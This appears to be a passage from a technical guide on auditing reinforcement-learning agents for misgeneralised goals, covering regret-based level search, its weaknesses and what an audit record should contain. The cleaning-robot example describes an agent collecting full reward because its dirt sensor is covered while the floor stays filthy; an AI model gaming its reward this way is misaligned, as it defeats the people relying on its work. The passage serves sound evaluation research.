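In the game with keys and chests, the weak point was the estimate of the best possible return. It came from the agent's own best attempts and tended to be too low. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.91, the agent averages 2.72, and its best attempt scored 2.75. The true regret is 0.19, but the estimated regret is only 0.03, so the adversary would probably discard the level. In the experiments, an adversary that relied on such estimates did not favour the levels with surplus keys. ACCEL did worse than even the simpler regret-based method, apparently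 because its greater freedom made the errors in the estimates more harmful.

### Choosing between a regret search and a ranking

A regret search relies on the reward being right even in unusual situations, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its sensor detects no dirt. If something covers the sensor, a robot that does nothing gets full reward and has no measured regret, so the search would miss this situation even though the floor is filthy. To test a named candidate such as "keep the sensor dark", a person could watch 20 recordings and judge the robot's behaviour without a reward function, but nobody could watch the many thousands of levels an adversary goes through.

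High regret also doesn't identify the cause. The mouse might lose reward because it prefers the corner or because it gets lost in long corridors, and the investigator needs a decorrelation test to tell the two apart. The search is therefore good for finding new candidates, especially when a simulator and a reliable score already exist. If the score is doubtful in unusual situations, most of the budget should go to named candidates.

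### What the written record should contain

If another team disagrees with one number in the ranking, they should be able to work out how changing it would affect the order. The table lists what they would need.

| Entry | What another team could challenge |
|---|---|
| The version of the agent behind each result, and its training stages | whether the result still applies |
| Each candidate's rule, predicted behaviour and any merged candidates | whether the rule picks out the right situations |
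| Counterexample share and average loss, with the number of levels checked | whether a larger sample would change them |
| Availability measurements, with the network and images used | whether they apply to this agent |
| Starting probabilities and their reasons, including a figure for unlisted goals | the judgements behind them |
| Harm estimates, with the range for deployment and the worst outcome | whether they leave anyone out |
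| The cost and realism of each test | whether a better test was affordable |
| Results of screens and tests, with baselines, numbers of runs and estimated detection rates | how much a pass is worth |
| Dropped and untested candidates, with reasons and the name of whoever accepted the risk | whether to restore any of them |
| Random audits and planted proxies, including the misses | how far to trust the method |

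The record should also limit its claims to what the team tested. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in this kind of training, and none reported enough to show that the bias had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. For an agent, the equivalent would be "version 3 passed tests for these 12 candidates", followed by the names of the untested ones.

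Once the starting probabilities and detection rates are written down, people can settle a disagreement with arithmetic or another experiment. In the opening example, the investigator assumed that only 20% of corner-seeking mice would pass the first test. Suppose a second team thinks the figure is 50%, because the cheese was never far from the corner. The corner's probability after the test is then 38% instead of 20%, and the wall's is 15%, so the corner goes back to the top of the list. The two teams can resolve the disagreement by repeating the test with the cheese further from the corner.
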